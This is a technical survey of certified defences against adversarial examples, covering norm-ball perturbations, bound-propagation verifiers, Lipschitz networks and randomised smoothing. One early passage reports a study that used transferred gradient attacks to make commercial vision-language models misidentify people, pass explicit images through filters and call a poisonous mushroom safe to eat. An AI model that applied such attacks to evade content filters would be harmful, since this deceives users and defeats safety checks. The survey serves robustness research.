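# Certified Defences Against Adversarial Examples: Scale, Randomisation and the Choice of Perturbation Set

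## What a certified defence guarantees

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the usual demonstration, an attacker changes a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now returns a different class. Two research groups, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy, described the effect in 2013, and others have since found it in audio systems, object detectors and anomaly detectors. A certified defence is a classifier with a mathematical proof that no change to its input within a stated set can alter its answer. Interest in such proofs grew because many defences without them had failed.

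### Attacks, and the defences that did not hold

Small random changes to an image rarely produce an adversarial example, so attackers compute the changes. The standard method is projected gradient descent. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and works out which change to the pixels would raise it fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, brings the total change back within the permitted limit if it is too large, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

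Computing the gradient requires access to a model's parameters, but an image that fools one model often fools others too. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used this to attack commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Using attack techniques about ten years old, they ran projected gradient descent on publicly available image encoders and passed the resulting pictures to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or to get an explicit image past a filter, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. In a separate demonstration, xAI's assistant Grok recommended a death cap mushroom as safe to eat.

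Many defences have been proposed too, but their record is poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine uncertified defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them appeared robust only because they spoiled the gradients used to search for adversarial examples, so the search failed even though the examples still existed. For instance, a defence might first clean the image with a step that has no usable derivative, which prevents the attacker from computing a gradient through it. But the cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can run the step normally when computing the classifier's output and treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This technique and two others broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, and accuracy under attack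 fell to 0% for four of the seven.

Researchers responded by testing new defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence in question, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used existing tools to circumvent thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had undergone some adaptive testing. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had warned of a closely related mistake. Researchers had tuned existing attacks, including their default settings, on existing defences, so an attack that failed against a new defence might only have needed adjusting. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later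 analysis had shown to be ineffective.

Adversarial training, an uncertified defence that teaches a model with adversarial examples generated during training, still had 47% accuracy on a common image test when Athalye and colleagues attacked it, and they did not find its gradients spoiled. But both the training and any later test only approximate the worst change to each image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that such a test can show only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example for a given prediction. Because an attacker needs only one adversarial example, a defender has to rule out all of them, which no finite list of attacks can do. A proof can do so for a precisely specified set of changes.

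### How large a change

The perturbation set is the set of altered versions of an input against which someone claims robustness. In nearly all of this research it is a ball, meaning every image within some distance ε of the original, and distance is usually measured in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. If δ is the list of changes to the image's coordinates (a colour image has three per pixel), its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), and its ℓ∞ norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign. If an attacker changes one coordinate by 3 grey levels and another by 4, the change measures 5 levels in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞.

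Researchers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, which is why so many radii are written as fractions with a denominator of 255. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 grey levels (black to white), 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 coordinates of a 224 × 224 colour image, the same ℓ2 change comes to about two thirds of a grey level each. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, by contrast, lets every coordinate change at once, each by at most 8 levels.

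Neither the ℓ∞ ball nor the ℓ2 ball contains the other, at least at the sizes in common use. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. An ℓ∞ limit of 8 levels allows all of them to change by 8 levels, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. That ℓ2 ball allows a single coordinate to change by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

### What kind of proof

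The proof is trivial for a linear classifier with two classes, which computes w·x + b and answers according to the sign. The distance from an input x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and no change with a smaller ℓ2 norm can flip the answer. That distance is a certified radius, which is a size of change, in a stated norm, up to which the prediction provably stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that having a certificate is different from being robust. A linear classifier always has a certificate, but its radius may be tiny. There may be no way to prove that a deep network is robust, even if it is very hard to fool.

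Deep networks have no such formula, and the methods for them differ in what it means when they refuse to certify an input. An exact, or "complete", method determines whether an adversarial example exists for a given network, input and radius. The most common kind of network unit, the ReLU, passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Each unit can therefore be on or off, and in the worst case the number of combinations to check doubles with every unit. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves it efficiently in all cases. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey with later updates, put the practical limit at around 100,000 units for networks whose training had made proofs easy, and around 10,000 for others.

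A conservative method ("sound but incomplete") gives up some of that precision for speed. It replaces the true set of outputs with a larger, simpler set that is sure to contain it. If every output in the larger set gives the same answer, the prediction is certified. If not, an adversarial example might exist, or the approximation might only have been too loose. Li and colleagues estimate that one well-studied approximation, which bounds each ReLU by straight lines, typically certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than an exact method would. A low certified score may therefore reflect a weak proof technique as much as a fragile model, and the score alone does not show which. This is why researchers use certified training, which shapes a network so that a particular kind of proof will work on it.

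Guarantees also differ in how firmly they hold. A deterministic method never certifies a prediction that an attacker could change within the radius. A probabilistic method estimates its radius from random samples, so it can issue a false certificate. The main example is randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Users set the permitted chance of a false certificate in advance, commonly at 0.1%. This chance comes from the sampling, so a stronger attack does not raise it. Deterministic guarantees have a smaller weakness in practice. Li and colleagues cite two groups who found that rounding errors in computer arithmetic made some exact verifiers unsound, and that an attacker could exploit this.

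### Scores, test sets and radii

Four measures of accuracy are easy to confuse. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set, which nobody can compute for large networks. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under the strongest attacks tried, and a better attack can only lower it. Certified accuracy is the share both classified correctly and proved robust at a stated radius. For a given model and radius, true robust accuracy lies between the certified and empirical figures, provided no certificate is false.

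The gap between the two bounds has been large. On CIFAR-10, the usual small test set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ radius is 8/255. At that radius, the best certified accuracy that Li and colleagues had found in peer-reviewed work by August 2022 was about 40%. The leading model of 2021 on *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) had an empirical robust accuracy of 66.56%. These are different models, so the gap reflects both loose proofs and real differences in robustness. Even robust models without certificates lose accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models scored between 82% and 94% on such images, and those directly matched with an ordinary network of the same architecture scored 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower than that network.

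The usual large test set is ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* sets an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For certified ℓ2 results, the usual radius depends on the method. Papers on smoothing tend to report results at 0.5 and 1.0, while papers on Lipschitz networks, which limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, tend to use 36/255, or about 0.14.

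Comparing certified accuracies at different radii or under different norms leads to mistakes. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 41.2% of ImageNet test images at radius 36/255 with a Lipschitz network, while Cohen and colleagues (2019) certified 37% at radius 1.0 with smoothing. At radius 1.0, the Lipschitz approach certified 22.4%, using a second model trained for the larger radius, so comparing the 41.2% with the 37% would wrongly suggest that it had a small lead. Comparing across norms is even more misleading, because the two scores then concern different sets of perturbed images.

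A small lead in certified robustness is weak evidence that one defence is better than another, even at the same norm and radius. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how much certified robustness varies when the same network is retrained from different random starting points, or seeds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the standard deviation reached 28.9%. In every study the paper surveyed, the reported improvement was smaller than the variation between seeds.

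### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction stays the same for every nearby image, but not that the prediction is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius but only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so measuring it requires the true labels. Researchers have these for a test set, but an operator does not have them for a new image and so learns only how stable the prediction is.

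It is not always desirable for a classifier's prediction to stay constant across a perturbation set. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ change of 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. The perturbation sets of a 3 and an 8 then share a point, so no classifier can give the right answer throughout both. Norm balls make sense only when they are small enough that the true label stays the same throughout, and researchers choose the standard radii with that in mind.

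The proof covers only perturbations inside the chosen set. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes almost every coordinate and usually takes it far beyond the standard radii, though a person would see the same picture. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. An average over test images also gives no guarantee against an attacker who can choose which image to alter. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a defence that stops 95% of attempts still fails against someone who prepares several variants and privately checks which one works.

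Researchers disagree about how to obtain certificates and how much they are worth. Some want to prove robustness from the network itself, either by bound propagation, which computes limits on every value in the network layer by layer, or by building networks with a small Lipschitz constant. Others prefer to smooth an ordinary classifier with random noise, because the proof then requires no knowledge of the classifier's internal structure. A third group doubts that certificates over norm balls are the right goal, because the balls poorly match what people perceive and what attackers do. It is not settled which of the first two approaches is better. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both Lipschitz networks and smoothing as the leading methods for ℓ2 changes.

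Researchers disagree on several questions that evidence can help to answer. Does certified accuracy keep rising as models and training sets grow, or does it level off? Does smoothing fail on inputs with very many coordinates? What does randomness contribute to a defence, and what are its drawbacks? Can the perturbation set match human perception and still allow a proof? Can any of these methods extend to language models, which take words as input and rarely output one of ten classes?

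## The case for proofs computed from the network itself

Certificates computed from a network's weights are deterministic, so they avoid the small chance of a false certificate that comes with randomised smoothing. They also need no random sampling. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, estimate that smoothing takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the classifier per input. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives its prediction and a certified radius in a single run.

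Bound propagation, the other main deterministic method, requires a separate program called a verifier, which can take minutes per image. But it does not need a specially designed network, and it can check many properties besides robustness in a norm ball. When a property is false, a complete verifier can return an adversarial example.

### Intervals and straight lines

The simplest version of bound propagation records only the lowest and highest value that each unit can take over the set of allowed inputs. Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

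h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose the input is (1, 1) and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. Both coordinates then lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so their sum lies between 1.8 and 2.2. This puts h1 in [1.8, 2.2] and h2 in [1.3, 1.7]. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest h2 from the lowest h1 to get a lower bound on y of 1.8 − 1.7 = 0.1, and the lowest h2 from the highest h1 to get an upper bound of 2.2 − 1.3 = 0.9. In fact y is 0.5 for every allowed input, because both units are on and the sum cancels. The interval calculation combines a low h1 with a high h2, which no input can produce.

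In a classifier, y would be a margin, which is the score (or logit) of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. A verifier certifies the prediction if its lower bound on the margin is positive for every rival. Intervals are good enough in this example, since they give a lower bound of 0.1. But if the attacker can change each input by 0.15, the interval for y widens to [−0.1, 1.1] and certification fails, even though y is still exactly 0.5.

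Linear relaxation fixes this by recording each unit as an expression in the inputs instead of a pair of numbers. The verifier first determines that both units are on throughout the set, so h1 equals x1 + x2 and h2 equals x1 + x2 − 0.5. Subtracting h2 from h1 then cancels the inputs and leaves 0.5.

Things get harder when a unit is on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Take the same network at input (0, 0), with changes of up to 0.5 to each coordinate. The sum s = x1 + x2 now ranges from −1 to 1, and both units can switch. No single linear expression equals ReLU(z) on both sides of zero, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. If z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then

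αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through its corner.

To find an upper bound on y, the verifier uses the upper line (s + 1)/2 for h1 and the lower line α(s − 0.5) for h2, so y is at most (s + 1)/2 − α(s − 0.5). A slope of α = 0 gives a bound of 1, and α = 1 gives 1.5. With α = 0.5, the terms in s cancel and the bound is 0.75. The same procedure gives a lower bound of −0.25. The true range of y is [0, 0.5], and plain intervals give [−0.5, 1].

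Verifiers optimise millions of such slopes by gradient ascent. This extra precision takes more computing time. For a network with l layers of w units each, Li and colleagues report that computing time grows as l·w² for intervals and l·w³ for linear relaxations.

### The convex barrier, and how to get past it

No other choice of lines can reduce the 0.75 in this example. The lower lines with slopes 0 and 1, together with the upper line, form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph (a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points). At s = 0.5, the real h1 is 0.5, but its triangle also includes 0.75. The triangle for h2 includes 0, so the relaxed problem allows y = 0.75.

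Salman and colleagues named this limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). A method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do no better than the triangle relaxation, however carefully it solves the relaxed problem. Li and colleagues report that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network.

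One way past the barrier is to relax several units jointly, which becomes expensive as the groups grow. The most successful approach is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. In the example, the verifier can split on whether h1 is on:

- If s is below 0, h1 is 0. The input to h2 is then below −0.5, so h2 is also 0, and y = 0.
- If s is between 0 and 1, h1 equals s exactly. Only h2 still needs a relaxation, and its lines put y between 0 and 0.5.

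One split has recovered the exact range. In general, the verifier bounds each case, drops those where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases remain or when it finds a real counterexample. Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time is still exponential, but in practice good bounds let the verifier drop many cases early.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these steps and runs them on graphics processors. The α refers to the adjustable slopes, and the β to a technique that includes the condition of each split ("this unit is on") in the bound calculation, so that every split also tightens the bounds on other units. The verifier can also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove impossible combinations of unit values from the relaxed problem.

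### Training networks that are easy to verify

Even the best verifiers can certify few inputs on networks that were not trained for certification. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) ran a complete verifier on adversarially trained seven-layer convolutional networks. With 1,000 seconds per image, it certified none of the first ten images in each test. These networks resist attacks fairly well, but too many of their units can switch on or off within the perturbation set for the verifier to handle.

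Certified training addresses this by including the bound in the training loss. The basic method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a box around each training image through the network to bound the output scores. It then computes the loss on the worst scores the bounds allow, which are the lowest for the true class and the highest for every other class. This worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on any adversarial example in the box, so reducing it makes the network provably more robust. Training usually begins with the ordinary loss and a tiny box, then gradually shifts to the worst-case loss and the full radius.

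In this line of work, the loosest bounds, plain intervals, have given the best results, although one would expect tighter bounds to produce better networks. Mao and colleagues cite research that attributes this to tighter relaxations making the loss less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights, and so hard to minimise.

Intervals have a cost too. For the bounds to be useful, the weights have to satisfy strong constraints, and training switches off many units to keep the boxes small. Both reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Newer methods therefore apply less of this pressure:

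- CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final output.
- SABR first attacks the image to find a damaging point in the perturbation set. It then propagates only a small box around that point.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss, (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP.

The losses in SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss. This does not weaken the final certificate, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

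Mao and colleagues retrained all these methods with the same network design, the same verifier and more careful tuning, then evaluated them on CIFAR-10 at two ℓ∞ radii. The same network with ordinary training had a clean accuracy of 91.27%.

| Training method | Clean (2/255) | Certified (2/255) | Clean (8/255) | Certified (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 88.67% | about 0% | 78.71% | about 0% |
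| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 48.25% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At the smaller radius, the mixed losses improve on IBP by about 8 points of certified accuracy and 11 points of clean accuracy. At the larger radius, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach a certified accuracy of a little over 35%.

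A better verifier would not help much at 8/255. The MTL-IBP network's empirical robust accuracy was 36.02%, so its certified accuracy is at most 0.6 points below its true robust accuracy. The losses come from the network itself, which misclassifies nearly half of unaltered images, while the adversarially trained network misclassifies about a fifth. The strongest adversarial training method in the comparison reached an empirical robust accuracy of 42.48%, about 7 points above the best certified figure.

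Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues found that six certified networks all failed to certify the same 452 of 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3. If the failures had been independent, they would have expected no such images. This suggests that some images are inherently hard to certify with any of these methods.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) question whether single pairs of numbers like those in the table compare methods fairly. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and earlier papers usually reported results for only one choice of settings. Kaulen et al. ran 300 automated tuning trials for each method and test, and kept every configuration that no other configuration beat on both measures. The older methods improved markedly. At 2/255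 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier result. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined set of best configurations, and they conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled since the first interval-based methods.

Researchers in this area often tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10, so published certified accuracies probably overstate performance on new images. The individual certificates remain valid, because tuning affects only how many images a network can certify.

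### What verifiers can solve now

The annual contest VNN-COMP measures progress in verification. Its organisers run every tool on rented hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple baseline, which runs one attack and then one round of linear bounds without any splitting, solved 46%.

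The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Writing a competitive verifier therefore no longer takes years of specialist programming, though Vibecheck's methods are largely established.

The overall share of 94% says little about large image classifiers. Almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Its results on other tasks vary widely:

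| Task | Parameters | Input dimensions | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 images, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet images, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
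| ImageNet images, VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The cGAN networks can be large, but they have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into small pieces. The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks because it covers only 18 properties, some of which let the attacker change only a single pixel. The image classifiers in the middle of the table are a fairer test, though the organisers' shares make them look somewhat harder than they are, because the people who proposed those problems removed the images that simple bounds could already certify and set a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

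Even on networks from certified training, the best verifier leaves some images unresolved. For a new set of contest problems, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer, and those runs took more than 800 hours of computing. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images unresolved. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% unresolved, so it could be either more or less robust than the standard one. On 60 problems from this collection, selected to include many hard ones, α,β-CROWN solved 63% within the contest's limits.

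Deterministic proofs do not depend on chance, but they can still be wrong because verifiers are large programs that can have bugs. The contest also tests for this. One problem set contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, in order to expose verifiers with faulty proof procedures. α,β-CROWN gave one answer there that the organisers scored as incorrect, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 incorrect answers in total, including missing counterexamples.

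Other problem sets cannot expose such errors. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had removed nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that verifiers can handle transformers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check them.

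### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz approach does without a verifier. Its designers build a network whose output can change only slowly, and read the certificate off the output. A network f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every input x and every change δ. Suppose that L is 1, and that the predicted class leads its nearest rival by a margin m. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close that gap by lowering one score and raising the other. A change of length r in the input moves the list of scores by a length of at most r. The attacker does best to split this movement equally, lowering one score by r/√2 and raising the other by r/√2. This closes the gap by 2r/√2, or √2·r. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as √2·r is less than m, so the certified ℓ2 radius is

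R = m/√2.

For a margin m and Lipschitz constant L, the radius is m/(√2·L), so a margin of 0.8 gives a radius of about 0.57 when L = 1. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the radius, because it multiplies both m and L by ten.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant L of a deep network is NP-hard, so researchers use an upper bound. The constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Common activation functions such as the ReLU have a constant of 1.

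The product of the layers' norms grows quickly with depth. Ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which shrinks the radius for a margin of 0.8 from 0.57 to about 0.0006. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose that odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and that even layers do the opposite. Each layer has norm 2, but each even layer undoes the one before it, so the ten layers together leave the input unchanged and the true constant is 1. In Delattre and Cao's example of a linear network with 110 layers, the true constant was about 235 and the product bound was about 10 billion.

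Dividing each matrix by its norm brings the product of the norms down to 1, but it also shrinks the directions that the layer did not stretch. In the alternating example, each layer would then keep one coordinate and quarter the other, so after ten layers both coordinates would be 1,024 times smaller. The bound of 1 would be valid, but the margins and the certified radii would almost vanish.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, which means that W can rotate or reflect a vector but cannot change its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 for the linear layers is exact at any depth. Activation functions can still lose information. The ReLU, for instance, sets negative values to zero, so some networks use functions closer to the absolute value.

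Ordinary training steps would not keep a matrix orthogonal, so designers often train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one. Two common conversions start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which is one whose transpose is −A. For any square matrix B, the matrix B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric.

The Cayley transform is W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each row has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the rows are at right angles, so W is a rotation. The transform works for any skew-symmetric A, but it requires a matrix inverse. For convolutional layers, designers first apply a Fourier transform to the weights.

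The matrix exponential of A is W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. W is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. A computer has to cut the infinite series short, so the computed W is only approximately orthogonal, and designers need to include enough terms to keep the error small.

A block reflector is a matrix W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V has a few linearly independent columns. Multiplying a vector by W reverses the part that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector keeps its length. VᵀV has only as many rows as V has columns, so inverting it takes little compute.

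Not every layer has to be exactly orthogonal. Many modern networks use residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output. If the function inside the block has a constant of 1, the whole block can have a constant of 2, so ten such blocks again give a bound of 1,024. One alternative, the convex potential layer, computes

x − (2/‖W‖₂²)·W·ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The subtracted term can at most reverse a direction and never stretches it, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Hu and colleagues note that such layers become nearly orthogonal during training.

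All these constructions restrict what a network can compute and make training slower. Before LipNeXt, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and many fitted even small datasets such as CIFAR-100 poorly. Hu and colleagues reached more than a billion parameters with LipNeXt by training orthogonal matrices directly. In return for these restrictions, certifying a new image after training takes almost no computation, because the certificate can be calculated from two scores, while bound propagation would need another run of the verifier.

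### Why attention resists both methods

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models and many image models, rely on attention, which in its ordinary form has no global Lipschitz constant. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. Attention then replaces each token with a weighted average over all of them, with weights that depend on dot products between tokens. Both sides of each dot product come from the input, so the dot products grow with the square of the input's magnitude.

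A small example shows why no constant can work. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, t and −t. Attention scores the first token against each of the three by multiplying them. Since the first token is 0, all the scores are 0 and the three weights are equal, so the output, which is the weighted average of the tokens, is 0. If the first token changes slightly, to ε, its scores become ε², εt and −εt, and the weight shifts from −t towards t. For small ε, the output is about ε(1 + 2t²)/3.

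With t = 10, a change of 0.01 moves the output by about 0.67, which is 67 times the change. With t = 100, a change of 0.001 moves it by about 6.7, which is more than 6,000 times the change. The ratio grows without bound as t increases, so no finite L covers all inputs.

Limiting the size of the tokens gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant, but the known bounds are large. According to Delattre and Cao, analyses that hold only near a given input produce bounds that grow with the square of the number of tokens, N. Attention that computes its weights from distances between tokens instead of dot products has a global constant, but the known bound on it still grows as N log N. For inputs of several thousand tokens, both bounds are too large to certify any meaningful radius.

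Bound propagation can handle attention on a limited set of inputs, but it has to relax products and exponentials as well as ReLUs. The vision transformers in the 2026 contest had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers had replaced one standard component to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still solved a smaller share of the problems on these transformers than on residual networks roughly 40 times larger. Designers of Lipschitz networks have mostly avoided attention. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt instead shifts some features to neighbouring positions, which mixes information across the image without changing the norm of the feature vector.

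## The case for smoothing a classifier with random noise

Bound propagation and Lipschitz networks both require analysing how a particular network behaves, layer by layer. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues doubted that this could work for large networks. They thought the decision boundary of such a network, the surface where its answer switches from one class to another, was too complicated to analyse in detail. They proposed instead to use the network as a component of a new classifier that is easy to certify without analysing the network itself.

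Randomised smoothing begins with any classifier f, the base classifier. To classify an input x, it adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs f on the noisy copy, and repeats this with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

An attacker can fool the base classifier f by finding a single nearby point where f is wrong, but to fool the smoothed classifier g, the attacker has to shift the whole cloud of noisy copies far enough for a different class to win the vote. The defender's task also becomes more familiar, because g is robust if f classifies noisy images well, and training a network to do that is ordinary supervised learning.

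### From differential privacy to a tight bound

The first guarantee for such a classifier came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Their method, PixelDP, borrows from a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. A randomised computation M is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the distribution of its output. For any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

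P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(d′) ∈ S) + γ,

where small values of β and γ mean strong privacy.

Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records, and measured the difference between two images with a norm. Privacy then limits how far an attacker can move the average score of each class. If the leading class has an average score of s_A, an attacker can lower it to (s_A − γ)/e^β at most. The attacker can raise a rival's score from s_B to e^β·s_B + γ at most. The prediction is therefore safe if

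s_A > e^(2β)·s_B + (1 + e^β)·γ.

For an ℓ2 change of length L, Gaussian noise provides this level of privacy if σ = L·√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β and β is at most 1. With σ fixed, a program can search for the largest L that passes the test.

Any computation on the output of a private computation is also private, so the rest of the network can be arbitrarily complicated. This allowed the team to certify an existing ImageNet classifier, Google's Inception-v3, by placing a small noisy autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) in front of it and briefly fine-tuning the classifier. This was the first certified defence on ImageNet. It certified about 60% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and reduced clean accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. That radius is very small, since changing a single coordinate by 26 grey levels would exceed it.

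Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained larger radii from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It has an adjustable order a, which is greater than 1 in their analysis. Their argument combines three facts:

- If an attacker moves the centre of the noise by δ, the divergence between the old and new clouds is a‖δ‖²/(2σ²).
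- Running a classifier on both clouds cannot increase the divergence.
- A new class can win the vote only if the divergence reaches a certain minimum, which depends on the vote shares of the top two classes.

The prediction therefore cannot change while a‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below that minimum, and a program can pick the order that gives the largest radius.

Cohen and colleagues then proved a third bound, which is the largest possible given only the vote shares. Suppose σ is 0.5, and f returns the leading class on 99% of noisy copies and a single rival on the other 1%. The certified radius is about 0.28 by the PixelDP formula, 0.95 by the Rényi formula and 1.16 by the third. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so the roughly fourfold increase comes entirely from better analysis.

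### The theorem and its proof

Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the leading class A on a noisy copy of x. Let pB be an upper bound on the probability of every other class. If pA is at least pB, then g returns A at x + δ for every change δ with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the corresponding z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With two classes, pB can be 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

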